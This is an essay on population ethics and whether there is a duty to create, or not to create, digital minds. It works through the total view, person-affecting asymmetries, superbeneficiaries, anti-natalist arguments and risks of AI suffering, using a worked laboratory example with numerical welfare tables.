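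1. If adding a happy person is neutral, having the child at 2 is exactly as good as having no child.
2. For the same reason, having no child is exactly as good as having the child at 1.
3. If one thing is exactly as good as a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, the first is exactly as good as the third.
4. So having the child at 2 is exactly as good as having the same child at 1.

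That would make a life at 1 as good as a life at 2, which is false because the child is better off at 2 and nobody is worse off. One of the first two steps must be wrong, so at most one level of welfare can be exactly as good as not existing.

One way out is to say that neither outcome is better, but that they are not exactly equal in value either. Two very different careers may be related in this way, so that a small pay rise in one would not make it the better career. We can then say that having the child at 2 is better than having the child at 1, but that neither is better or worse than having no child.

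Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. Here is a version of his argument with small numbers:

| World | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | Does not exist |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B is the same as A except that it has an extra person with a life worth living, so if adding people is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it contains more welfare (16 units rather than 14) and shares it more equally, so C is not worse than A either. But compared with A, C gives the third person one unit less welfare, which is bad, and adds one person, which is supposed to be neutral. Something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad overall, but if C is not worse than A, the neutral addition has cancelled out the loss.

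Broome thinks this makes neutrality useless in practice. He expects global warming to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and to change how many people are ever born. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, the combined effect could be neutral despite all those deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad. Rabinowicz (2009) maintains in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that neutrality is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

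Broome's argument is about what makes the world better, whereas the happiness claim is about what we have reason to do. A couple could consistently say that they may have the child at 2 or have no child, but may not have the child at 1 if they could have it at 2. Similarly, in Parfit's case, you may save both of the stranger's arms or neither, but not just one. So the argument does not directly refute the happiness claim. But if Broome is right, adding a happy person usually makes the world better or worse, and it would be surprising if making the world better were never a reason to act.

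### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids all these difficulties by counting everyone's welfare equally, whether or not they would have existed anyway. If w₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, w₂ the second person's, and so on for all the people who ever live, the value of an outcome is:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

On this view, a happy life adds to the total and a miserable one subtracts from it. The only neutral level is zero, so Broome's argument does not count against the view.

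If people must also do whatever brings about the best outcome, they have a duty to create happy beings whenever those beings' happiness would exceed the welfare everyone else would lose. Suppose a child would have a lifetime welfare of +50, and having the child would reduce the parents' welfare by 10 and other people's by 5. Total welfare would rise by 35, so the couple would have a duty to have the child unless they could do even more good in some other way. The same test would then apply to the next child.

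The total view also leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful lives, however good those lives are. For example, 10 billion people with wonderful lives at +100 each have a total of 1 trillion units of wellbeing, while 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living at +1 each have a total of 2 trillion. The total view therefore implies that the second population is better.

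Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the repugnant conclusion, and they can point out that the alternatives have serious problems too. Economists often use average welfare instead of the total, but then adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is happier. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount, called the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding it up. A life then improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. With a critical level of 5, the 2 trillion people at +1 would count as −4 each, which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

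Broome argues that no critical level will satisfy us. A low level implies that existing people should make sacrifices to bring moderately happy people into existence, while a high one implies that they should make sacrifices to prevent people from having modestly good lives. Both implications are hard to accept, though it isn't clear that either is harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion.

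### A weak reason to create and a strong reason to care

Happiness in new lives could count to some degree without counting as much as anyone else's. Most people think that saving a child from malaria is much more important than paying for fertility treatment so that an extra child is born, but it doesn't follow that the extra child's happiness has no importance.

The philosopher Richard Chappell explains the difference by saying we have two kinds of reason to help an existing child. More happiness makes the world better, and our help also benefits this particular child, whom we ought to care about. Before we create someone, there is no particular child to care about, so only the first kind applies. On this view, having a child is a good thing to do, but we wrong no one if we don't.

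McMahan reaches a similar position and ranks four reasons, from strongest to weakest, where the amounts of good or harm are equal:

1. not to harm someone who exists anyway;
2. not to create someone who will suffer that harm;
3. to benefit someone who exists anyway;
4. to create someone who will enjoy that benefit.

He thinks the gap between the first two is small, because agony is terrible for the person who suffers it whether or not they would otherwise have existed. The gap between the last two is larger, because an existing person who misses out on a benefit is worse off for it, while a person we never create is not.

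This is the most plausible of the positions so far, because it explains why misery matters more than happiness without making happiness worthless. But McMahan acknowledges a problem with it. Suppose we count harms twice as heavily as benefits. A life with 11 units of good and 10 of bad is worth living, but it scores 11 − 20 = −9. A hundred such lives score −900, while one life with 100 units of bad and no good scores only −200. So we would have a stronger reason to avoid creating a hundred people with lives worth living than to avoid creating one person whose life is nothing but misery. Gustaf Arrhenius calls results like this sadistic conclusions. McMahan thinks his own view may avoid them, but admits that it conflicts with common sense in other ways. He suspects that our beliefs about creating people are too confused for any consistent theory to satisfy them all.

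### The laboratory case

To apply the total view to the laboratory's choice, we first work out the expected welfare of one artificial mind, which has a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −50:

(0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −50) = 9.5 − 2.5 = 7

A million minds at 7 units each come to 7 million units. Subtracting the 1 million that existing people lose leaves 6 million. The tool is worth 2 million, so on the total view the laboratory should create the minds.

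If happiness in new lives counts for nothing but misery counts in full, the 9.5 disappears:

(0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × −50) = −2.5

A million minds at −2.5 each total −2.5 million, and the loss to existing people lowers the total to −3.5 million. So the laboratory should build the tool, and even doing nothing is better than creating the minds.

For positions in between, the answer depends on how much weight they give to happiness in new lives. If it counts for half as much as other welfare, each mind is worth 4.75 − 2.5 = 2.25, and creating them all is worth 2.25 million − 1 million = +1.25 million. That is better than nothing but worse than the tool. Creating the minds is better than the tool only if their happiness gets more than about 58% of full weight. Similarly, if there is a critical level, creating the minds is better than the tool only if that level is below 4. On McMahan's ranking the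 tool has a further advantage, because harm to existing people counts more heavily than any benefit.

| Happiness in new lives counts | Creating the minds | Building the tool | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full (total view) | +6 million | +2 million | The minds |
| Half as much | +1.25 million | +2 million | The tool |
| Not at all | −3.5 million | +2 million | The tool |

The bottom row points to a further problem for the happiness claim. Even if creating the minds cost existing people nothing, it would still be worth −2.5 million, because a small chance of misery would count against it and a large chance of happiness would not count for it. Human children also have some chance of a miserable life. In a summary of work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Southan, in *Summary*, explains that the asymmetry therefore seems to imply that we should stop having children, a conclusion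 that Mogensen rejects. (David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from a different asymmetry, between the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure.)

One response is that happiness can make up for misery without being a reason to create anyone. Plackovic describes Frick's example of a tennis champion considering a charity match against an amateur. Losing points would embarrass him, and winning them would gain him nothing because everyone expects him to win, so the points he would win are no reason to play. But if he wants to help the charity, the few points he would lose are no reason to stay at home, because he would easily win. Likewise, a couple who want a child can justify the risk that it will be miserable by its probable happiness.

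If we let happiness cancel misery in this way, the minds' expected happiness of 9.5 offsets their expected misery of 2.5, and the surplus happiness doesn't count. That leaves the loss of 1 million to existing people, so the tool is still the better choice. But this goes further than letting the happy parts of a life make up for its unhappy parts. If the laboratory's design is flawed, every mind will be miserable, and it will be no consolation to them that they would probably have been happy.

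### Why a real reason may still not be a duty

Broome ends his attack on neutrality by allowing that a couple may have no duty to have a child, even if the child's happy life would make the world better.

The most obvious explanation is the burden on the parents. Pregnancy is hard and sometimes dangerous, and raising a child takes many years. Like giving a kidney to a stranger, this may be too much to demand. The burden of a duty to procreate would also fall mostly on women, and it is hard to see how anyone could legitimately enforce such a duty. Plackovic considers these objections and defends a duty to have children anyway, but because existing people's basic needs depend on institutions that need new people to keep them going, not because the children would be happy.

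Burdens can't fully explain why people seem to have no duty to have children. Broome describes a couple for whom the advantages and disadvantages of having a child are exactly balanced. Few people would say they must have one. They seem free to decide because it is their body, their home and their life, and a duty would take that decision away even if it didn't make them worse off.

Earl thinks that this doesn't go far enough, because a conscientious person considers every relevant moral reason they know of. If a possible child's happiness were a reason, most of us would have failed to consider it many times, and it seems absurd to criticise us for that. But we often overlook weak reasons without being bad people. For example, I could probably cheer up a stranger on my way to work by complimenting his coat, but nobody thinks less of me if the idea never occurs to me.

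So the total view's figure of +6 million establishes that the laboratory has a duty to create the minds only if people must always do what is best. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that the outcome would be better and still ask who would bear the loss. Parents who have a child take on most of the burden themselves, but the laboratory would pass the loss on to other people, and we are not told that they have agreed to it. A duty to create the minds would be a duty to impose that loss on them for the sake of beings who, if the laboratory did nothing, would never exist to miss anything.

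## Whether digital minds change that answer

Creating digital minds, meaning artificial minds that run on computers, might produce far more welfare than human reproduction could, and nobody would have to go through a pregnancy or bring the minds up. So there might be a stronger reason to create them than to have children, and less of an excuse not to.

### How digital minds could gain more than humans

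Utilitarianism is the theory that we should produce as much total welfare as possible. Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain so much from other people's sacrifices that the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computers could make such beings possible. They prefer the politer term "superbeneficiary", a being that gains far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. They describe nine ways to create one, and four of them matter most here.

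The simplest route to a superbeneficiary is copying. A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise, but anyone with enough hardware could quickly copy a fully developed digital mind. The superbeneficiary here is the whole population of copies, and no member has to be happier than an ordinary person. Millions of such lives are easy to imagine, whereas Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives.

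Another route is speed. Computer chips run at clock speeds millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom believe digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through about 83 years in a calendar month.

Digital minds might also have a greater capacity for pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while a single meal improves those chances by much less. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Boredom also reduces our pleasure over time. Engineers wouldn't have to give a digital mind either trait.

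Finally, digital minds might need fewer resources than humans. They could do without food, housing and clean air, and computer hardware has become far cheaper over time. Shulman and Bostrom give the hypothetical example of an amount of energy that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life.

Some of the other routes depend on a particular theory of welfare. If a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, a designer could create minds whose lives go well because their only wish is for at least fourteen stars to exist, which is already true. Some versions of the theory avoid this result by excluding unreasonable wishes.

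The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* were sceptical about individual digital minds with enormous capacities for welfare, but took large numbers of digital minds much more seriously. The survey asked them to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how much of all digital welfare ten years later would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some doubted that companies would have any commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything. But their median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

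Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also expects many digital minds, perhaps hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, so these figures may include systems that feel nothing.

### Ten times as many minds

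Suppose cheaper hardware lets our laboratory create 10 million minds instead of 1 million, while existing people still lose 1 million units of welfare. Each mind's expected welfare is still 7 units, so on the total view creating them is worth 70 million − 1 million = +69 million units. If happiness in new lives doesn't count and misery counts in full, each mind is worth −2.5 units, and creating them is worth −25 million − 1 million = −26 million.

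| Happiness in new lives counts | 1 million minds | 10 million minds | Building the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full (total view) | +6 million | +69 million | +2 million |
| Half as much | +1.25 million | +21.5 million | +2 million |
| Only to offset misery | −1 million | −1 million | +2 million |
| Not at all | −3.5 million | −26 million | +2 million |

The larger number greatly strengthens the total view's case for creating the minds, but it also strengthens the opposing case. We can't use it to decide which view is right. Someone who thinks happiness in new lives is no reason to create them has no more reason to create ten million than one million. If happiness can offset misery but surplus happiness doesn't count, the extra minds make no difference.

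Scale does affect people who give happiness in new lives some weight, but less than full weight. With a million minds, that happiness needed about 58% of full weight for the minds to be better than the tool, but with ten million it needs only about 29%. Someone who gives it half weight should now prefer the minds. Below about 26%, however, each mind's possible misery outweighs its discounted happiness, so adding more minds makes things worse. People who think a possible being's happiness is a weak reason to create it therefore need to decide how much weight to give it.

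The result also depends on the 5% risk of misery, which is an invented figure. In the expert survey, a fifth of those who answered expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative overall. If the risk in the laboratory case were 20%, each mind's expected welfare would be −2. Creating the minds would then be wrong even on the total view, and creating ten million would be worse than creating one million.

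On the total view, running the original million minds for ten times as much subjective time could produce the same +69 million as having ten million minds. But person-affecting views can treat the two cases differently, because speeding up an existing mind may benefit it, while copying it doesn't.

A greater capacity for pleasure could change the balance between happiness and misery. If a good life were worth +100 and a bad one still −50, a million minds would be better than the tool as long as their happiness got at least about 6% of full weight. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds might also be capable of misery beyond anything humans experience.

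This arithmetic assumes that ten copies of a mind count as ten minds. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. But they had earlier acknowledged that an exact copy might be another instance of the same person instead of a new one. If ten copies living exactly the same life count only once, the laboratory achieves nothing by making the other nine. The minds may also be hard to count. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips could hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends.

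### Who would bear the burden

The argument that parenthood is too burdensome to be a duty is much weaker when applied to digital minds. If the laboratory's loss of 1 million units were spread evenly over 8 billion people, each would lose one eight-thousandth of a unit. That may still be an imposition, but it is far smaller than giving up a kidney.

A company also can't claim, as a couple can, that the decision is about its own body and home. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that creates an AI called Emma. It points out that a company has no welfare of its own, so creating Emma can't enrich its life as having children can enrich a person's, and that liberal autonomy doesn't support its freedom to create her. The paper uses these points to discuss whether creating Emma would be wrong, but they also weaken a company's claim to be free to refuse. The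 company's engineers could still object to spending their careers on the project.

Some of the burdens remain. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) develops Schwitzgebel and Garza's comparison between the creators of AI and parents. Creators would bring a being into existence without its consent, shape how it thinks, and be responsible for the conditions it lives in. A digital mind wouldn't need the physical care a child does, but someone would have to keep paying for its electricity.

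Superbeneficiaries could also make demands on everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that pays digital minds and humans equally. If the minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. They compare this to a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. In that world, governments would probably limit the number of babies, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money in advance to support each child.

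So we might eventually have to give up more than the laboratory's 1 million units. Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason not to create "posthumans", beings with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being than ours, because we could have to sacrifice our interests to theirs. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If superbeneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create enormous wealth. But someone would have to make sure the minds kept to the agreement once they greatly outnumbered us.

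Even if creating digital minds required no sacrifice from anyone, some arguments against a duty to create them would still apply. Pummer imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke without making anyone else worse off. Zeke would suffer for 60 years and never be happy. On the person-affecting view Pummer describes, pressing the button is wrong because Zeke's life would be so bad for him. But if Zeke would have 60 happy years instead, this view doesn't require you to press it, because nobody misses out if you don't.

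On Frick's view the answer is the same, because our reasons to make people happy apply only if those people exist. Bykvist and Campbell's criticisms of his view don't depend on what a mind is made of either. Fasulo (2020), in *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents*, says we would have no duty to create conscious life even if it took only the tiniest effort, unless consciousness would otherwise cease to exist.

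So digital minds should change the answer for people who think that only the burden on parents prevents a duty to have happy children, because creating a digital mind would be a small burden. The answer stays the same for people who think that a possible being's happiness is no reason to create it.

### Whether resource use overrides the duty

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, considers what different moral theories imply about creating superbeneficiaries. On a utilitarian view, people ought to increase the total quantity and quality of pleasure, whoever enjoys it, so if machines could enjoy far more pleasure than humans, people may have a duty to create them. On a Kantian view, which bases duties on the value of rational agency, she thinks there is probably no such duty. We have duties to rational beings who exist, and possible ones matter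 only when we are deciding how to treat beings who will be created. She does not intend this as a careful account of what Kant himself would have said.

Not every utilitarian has to accept a duty to create superbeneficiaries, because that duty comes from the total view. In a 1967 text reprinted in *Intergenerational Justice*, Narveson interprets classical utilitarianism as saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which doesn't imply that there should be as many happy people as possible. A utilitarian who follows Narveson can care a great deal about happiness without having the duty.

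Conklin argues that even if there is a pro tanto duty to create superbeneficiaries, other considerations override it. She uses a mild form of anti-natalism. Some anti-natalists think that humanity is too wicked to continue, or that life is too painful to impose on anyone. The view Conklin draws on instead values human life, and says that people should have fewer children for now because human numbers are driving climate change that threatens our survival. She then makes a parallel argument about AI:

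1. Digital minds need hardware, which takes rare earth metals to make and a lot of energy to run.
2. A duty to create more and more minds would use up these metals quickly. Even a stable population would use them up eventually, because hardware wears out and recycling is inefficient.
3. Without replacement hardware, the minds would in effect die.
4. Making and running them would also worsen climate change, which endangers humans as well as the computers and power grids that the minds depend on.
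5. So we have a duty not to create superbeneficiaries, and it overrides any duty to create them.

She allows that this duty may be only temporary.

The argument depends on facts about hardware and energy that could change. Engineers might find ways to replace scarce materials with common ones, generate cleaner power or recycle more of the metal. Conklin doubts that recycling will work, because people have struggled to recycle even glass. But most people don't gain much by recycling a bottle, and they might try harder if a mind's survival depended on it.

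Shiller expects there to be enough computing power for most of the ways people will want to use digital minds. This only partly answers Conklin, because a duty to create as much happiness as possible would continue even after people had all the digital minds they wanted.

A more basic problem is that superbeneficiaries are, by definition, unusually good at turning resources into welfare. When energy is scarce, utilitarians have more reason to give it to whoever gains the most from it. If the same energy could support either 1 month of human life or 120 months of digital life, scarcity would be a stronger reason against having human children than against creating digital minds.

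Conklin points out that a small enough human population could live on renewable resources, whereas digital minds need metals that will run out. But this shows only that a society of digital minds couldn't last forever. On the total view, happy lives still count after they end, so a society that flourished for ten thousand years before it ran out of metal would have been well worth creating, provided it didn't do too much damage to anyone else.

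The damage to existing people is a more serious objection, but how strong it is depends on how large the damage is. The 10 million minds in the laboratory case have a total expected welfare of 70 million units. On the total view, creating them is better than building the tool unless existing people lose more than 68 million units, which is 68 times the loss in the example. Climate damage could conceivably be that large. If it were, the laboratory should build the tool, although the tool would need chips and electricity too. For someone who accepts the total view, Conklin's argument is a good reason to limit how many minds people create and how quickly, but it doesn't show that they should never create any.

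### Whether we would be denying them sentience

Some people think it would be unethical not to create sentient AIs because this would deny them sentience. Wood (2024) reports in *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?* that he heard this objection at an AI summit. He had suggested that developers explore ways to avoid giving advanced AI an autonomous will or fully general reasoning, since these features might make it dangerous.

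Wood replies that the objection slips from one claim to another. The first is that if a sentient AI existed, it would be wrong to keep it as a slave. The second is that if a non-sentient AI existed, it would be wrong to prevent a redesign that would make it sentient. Most people accept the first claim, but the second doesn't follow, because a non-sentient tool has no interest in becoming sentient. The word "deny" makes this easy to miss, but you can only deny a pension to someone who exists.

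There may be exceptions. If a system can have interests without feeling anything, as some philosophers believe, then a non-sentient AI might want to become sentient, and we might wrong it by refusing to help. But such an AI would already be an artificial mind, and a duty to help it wouldn't imply a duty to create it.

Wood concludes that humans have no moral obligation to create sentient beings "that have not yet been conceived". His reply doesn't establish this, because the total view's case for creating happy minds doesn't depend on the claim that a possible AI is missing out on anything.

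He also accuses longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, of a similar sleight of hand when they move from obligations to people in different places to obligations to people in different times. He says this extension makes sense for people who already exist, but gives him no reason to change what he does today just so that more people are born in 3024. He may be right about adding people, but we can also owe something to people who don't exist yet. Someone who buries a bomb with a 150-year timer does wrong, even if none of the victims has been born yet.

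*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports a version of the argument that doesn't depend on owing anything to possible AIs, which is that it would be regrettable to deprive the universe of new forms of consciousness. But the universe has no interests, so we can't wrong it. The absence of a valuable kind of mind may still be regrettable, as the absence of a tenth Beethoven symphony may be, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to create either.

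### Which minds to create

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, distinguishes actual beings from potential beings, who don't exist now and never will unless we create them. A being that doesn't exist yet can still be actual, so there is a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm someone who comes into existence tomorrow. This explains why burying the bomb is wrong, without implying that we owe anything to minds that nobody will ever create.

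None of Bostrom's seven principles requires anyone to create a new being. Under several of them, creators should generally not create people whose lives are likely not to be worth living, and they should make fair provision for the beings they do create. They also share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent they could control how those creations turned out. Under others, it makes no moral difference in itself whether a being is made of silicon or living tissue, or whether someone designed it.

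Bostrom also says that we ought not to create beings we expect to harm the interests of existing people. This seems to forbid creating the minds in the laboratory case, however many there would be and however happy. But as an absolute rule it is too strict, since it would also forbid having a child who would take someone else's place at a good school. It is more plausible as a reason against creating such beings, which other reasons could outweigh.

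Under one of the principles, which Bostrom calls procreative beneficence, creators choosing between possible beings have a pro tanto reason to create the one they expect to have the life most worth living. If two possible beings would be equally good or bad for everyone else, the creator ought to create the one with the better prospects. For example, suppose a safer design would create different minds at no extra cost and cut the risk of misery from 5% to 1%, raising each mind's expected welfare from 7 to 9.4 units. If the laboratory is going to create minds, it ought to use the safer design.

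A reason to create one being instead of another is not a reason to create either. Bostrom's principle also doesn't always favour superbeneficiaries over ordinary digital minds, because superbeneficiaries might compete with existing people for resources and so wouldn't be equally good for everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman later suggest that we should prefer to create minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds would be powerful.

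In that later paper, they also propose that superintelligent digital minds "should be brought into existence" and allowed to thrive. This goes further than Bostrom's original principles, but they propose it very tentatively, alongside proposals to give every human a fantastically good life. They don't say that it would be wrong not to create such minds, so they don't claim that there is a duty to create them. They also want governments to regulate the creation of digital minds, because a company that creates them for profit may lack the sympathy that parents normally have for their children.

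## Whether creating artificial minds is wrong

If creating artificial minds is wrong, we have a duty not to create them. Most arguments that it is wrong appeal to the interests of the minds themselves. They might suffer, and nobody could ask them beforehand whether they wanted to exist. However, children also suffer and come into existence without being asked.

Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, examines three authors' arguments against creating AI that might be conscious. He finds that their reasoning, applied consistently, implies that having children is at best morally problematic. So people who oppose creating artificial minds but see nothing wrong with parenthood need to find a morally relevant difference between the two.

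Anti-natalists don't have to explain why creating artificial minds is wrong but having children isn't, because they think that having children is wrong too. But Chomanski argues that they can accept the creation of some possible artificial minds, so they need a further argument to show that creating artificial minds is always wrong.

### Whether coming into existence is always a harm

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm to the one who comes into existence. He compares a world in which a person exists with a world in which that person never exists:

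| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

As far as pain is concerned, never existing is better. As far as pleasure is concerned, Benatar thinks never existing is no worse, because there is nobody to miss the pleasure. We can set out his argument like this:

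1. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
2. The absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone.
3. So a person who never exists avoids the pains of life without losing out on its pleasures.
4. So existing is worse than never existing for anyone whose life would contain some pain.
5. It is wrong to create people if existing is worse for them.
6. So it is wrong to create anyone whose life would contain some pain.

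None of these steps mentions human beings, so the argument applies equally to any artificial mind that can feel pain.

Benatar supports his table by arguing that it explains judgments many people share. One is the procreation asymmetry. Another is that we are sad to hear that people on a distant island live in misery, but we aren't sad that some other island has no happy people on it.

Critics reply that Benatar should treat pain and pleasure alike, so that if the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, the absence of pleasure is bad even when nobody misses it. Benatar answers that his asymmetry is a claim about value, not logic, and that if we reject it, we lose our explanation of the judgments it supports. But there are other explanations, such as Frick's theory of conditional reasons, which explains the procreation asymmetry without implying that a happy person's existence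 is a harm.

The step from the table to the conclusion is also doubtful. Suppose a life contains 9 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. If the absence of that pain is worth +1 and the absence of the pleasure is worth 0, then existing scores 9 − 1 = 8, while never existing scores 1. Benatar rejects this calculation because he denies that pleasure gives existing any advantage over never existing. He compares Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, with Healthy, who can't recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy.

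This comparison isn't convincing, because recovering quickly is good only as a remedy for illness, whereas hearing a favourite song is good even for someone who wasn't in pain. *Against Anti-natalism* describes a girl who scratches her knee in a playground and is soon back on her feet, grinning. If her whole life is like this, it is very hard to believe that her parents wronged her by creating her.

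Chomanski's challenge is no objection to Benatar, who accepts that having children is wrong. But his argument condemns fewer artificial minds than one might expect. It depends entirely on the bad things in a life, so it gives no reason against creating a mind whose life contains nothing bad. No human child has a life like that, but engineers might one day be able to build a mind that does. They would have to remove more than physical pain, since disappointment and frustration are bad too. (*Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism* (2021) also draws on developments in biotechnology and AI, to challenge anti-natalism itself.)

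*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* raises a different worry about whether artificial minds could flourish. If general intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it, then creating a new intelligent species means giving it a trait that undermines its prospects. But a species can die out after most of its members have lived good lives, and a mind's life isn't bad for it just because its civilisation will end. The argument would also count against having human children, who already belong to an intelligent species.

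### Imposing harm without consent

It is usually wrong to injure people without their consent, but a rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm while pulling him out of a burning car, because the driver would otherwise die. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin contrasts rescues like this with the case of a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island. He can't reach them or ask them anything, so he drops gold from an aeroplane, and one piece breaks a man's arm. The gold may benefit the man much more than the injury harms him, but the donor still seems to have wronged him.

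Creating someone seems more like dropping the gold than like the rescue. Someone we don't create is not in any danger, so creating them doesn't save them from anything.

1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent just to give them benefits, when this doesn't save them from a greater harm.
2. Anyone who creates a sentient being exposes it to serious harms, such as suffering and death.
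3. The being can't consent to its creation, and creating it doesn't save it from a greater harm.
4. So it is wrong to create sentient beings.

Shiffrin herself does not conclude that having children is always wrong. Magnusson (2026) reports in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that several philosophers have tried to avoid that conclusion, some by rejecting the principle about imposing harm.

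Lang argues that Shiffrin's reasoning fails for children but succeeds for sentient AI. Parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created, and to do so without being deluded. People who create a sentient AI can't reasonably expect this of the AI. Lang concludes that it is ordinarily permissible to have children and impermissible to create sentient AI, a view Lang calls "anti-AI-natalism".

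This answers Chomanski's challenge directly, because it identifies a difference between the two cases and explains why it matters. The difference is also real, since parents know that billions of people have been glad to be alive and that their child will have a similar body and similar needs. Nobody has comparable evidence about artificial minds.

One difficulty is that later endorsement isn't the same as consent. Even if the donor could have predicted that the man on the island would end up glad of the gold, it isn't clear that the donor was entitled to drop it. A defender of Lang could reply that the donor overrode the wishes of a man who already existed, while nobody has wishes before they exist. If so, parents may have no better substitute for consent than knowing that their children will probably endorse their lives.

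Lang's argument also depends on ignorance, since it rules out creating a mind only while its creators can't tell how it will feel about its life. A digital copy of a volunteer's brain might remember volunteering, and if it lived in decent conditions, its creators would have some reason to expect its approval. A mind with an unfamiliar design is much harder to predict. The best evidence about such minds would come from creating them, which the argument rules out. Researchers might still learn something useful from studying animals and human brains, or minds that someone else had created wrongly or by accident.

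### The risk of suffering on a vast scale

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, has called for a decades-long moratorium on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that artificial minds might suffer before anyone realised that they could, and that their suffering might be more intense than ours or of a kind we can't imagine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2026 work by Dung, who argues that the suffering of AI systems is a serious near-term risk.

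Beckers, in *AAAI*, develops the worry into an argument for a permanent ban. He addresses it to people who believe both that an AI could be superintelligent and that an AI could suffer. He is sceptical of both assumptions himself, but thinks that anyone who makes them should accept the following argument:

1. If an AI could have far more intelligence than any human, it could also suffer far more than any human.
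2. Humanity can certainly avoid this "supersuffering" by not trying to create a conscious AI.
3. The possibility that the AI would instead feel extreme pleasure doesn't make the risk acceptable, because avoiding suffering is more important than creating pleasure.
4. The expected benefits to humans don't make it acceptable either.
5. So humanity has a duty not to create a conscious AI.

Beckers defends the first step by arguing that, without a theory of what makes intelligence special, we have no reason to think that only intelligence could rise far above the human level. He adds that suffering accumulates more easily than intelligence. Two identical minds may be no cleverer than one, but torturing both causes more suffering than torturing one.

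Artificial minds could suffer greatly even if nobody is cruel to them. Beckers imagines engineers who want an AI to care about people, and so make it feel any suffering it observes. If it made a million decisions a second and reviewed every recording of human history before each one, it would experience all the recorded suffering a million times a second. A simple fault could also cause a great deal of suffering. If a mind ran at a thousand times human speed and something went wrong over an unattended weekend, it would suffer for about five and a half years of its own time.

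Beckers considers the objection that many ordinary activities also risk extreme suffering, since even a cure for cancer might save a future dictator. He replies that no acceptable policy could rule out extreme human suffering, whereas refusing to create conscious AI would certainly prevent such AI from suffering. Having no more children would also prevent all future human suffering, but he does not consider this acceptable because it would cause human extinction.

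This reply works only if we compare policies for the whole of humanity. A couple can prevent their own child from suffering by not having it, and humanity will carry on without that child. But a single laboratory can't guarantee that no AI will suffer, because another laboratory may create one that does. So Beckers's point about what is avoidable doesn't distinguish a laboratory's decision from a couple's. It makes a better case for a collective ban than for an individual duty on each laboratory.

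A better reply to Chomanski is that creating artificial minds could cause suffering on a much larger scale. A couple who have a child risk creating one miserable person, whose suffering is limited by a human body and lifespan. A developer who copies a faulty design could create millions of miserable minds that never die of old age. Someone could reasonably accept the ordinary risks of parenthood but not this one.

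The claim that suffering matters more than pleasure also needs more support. Beckers imagines a button that is equally likely to break a random person's leg or heal someone else's broken leg. Most people wouldn't press it, but this may be because pressing it risks injuring one person to help another. Their refusal doesn't show how much happiness would justify a risk of misery in the same mind's life. Someone could think that suffering matters somewhat more than pleasure and still think that a small risk of suffering is worth taking.

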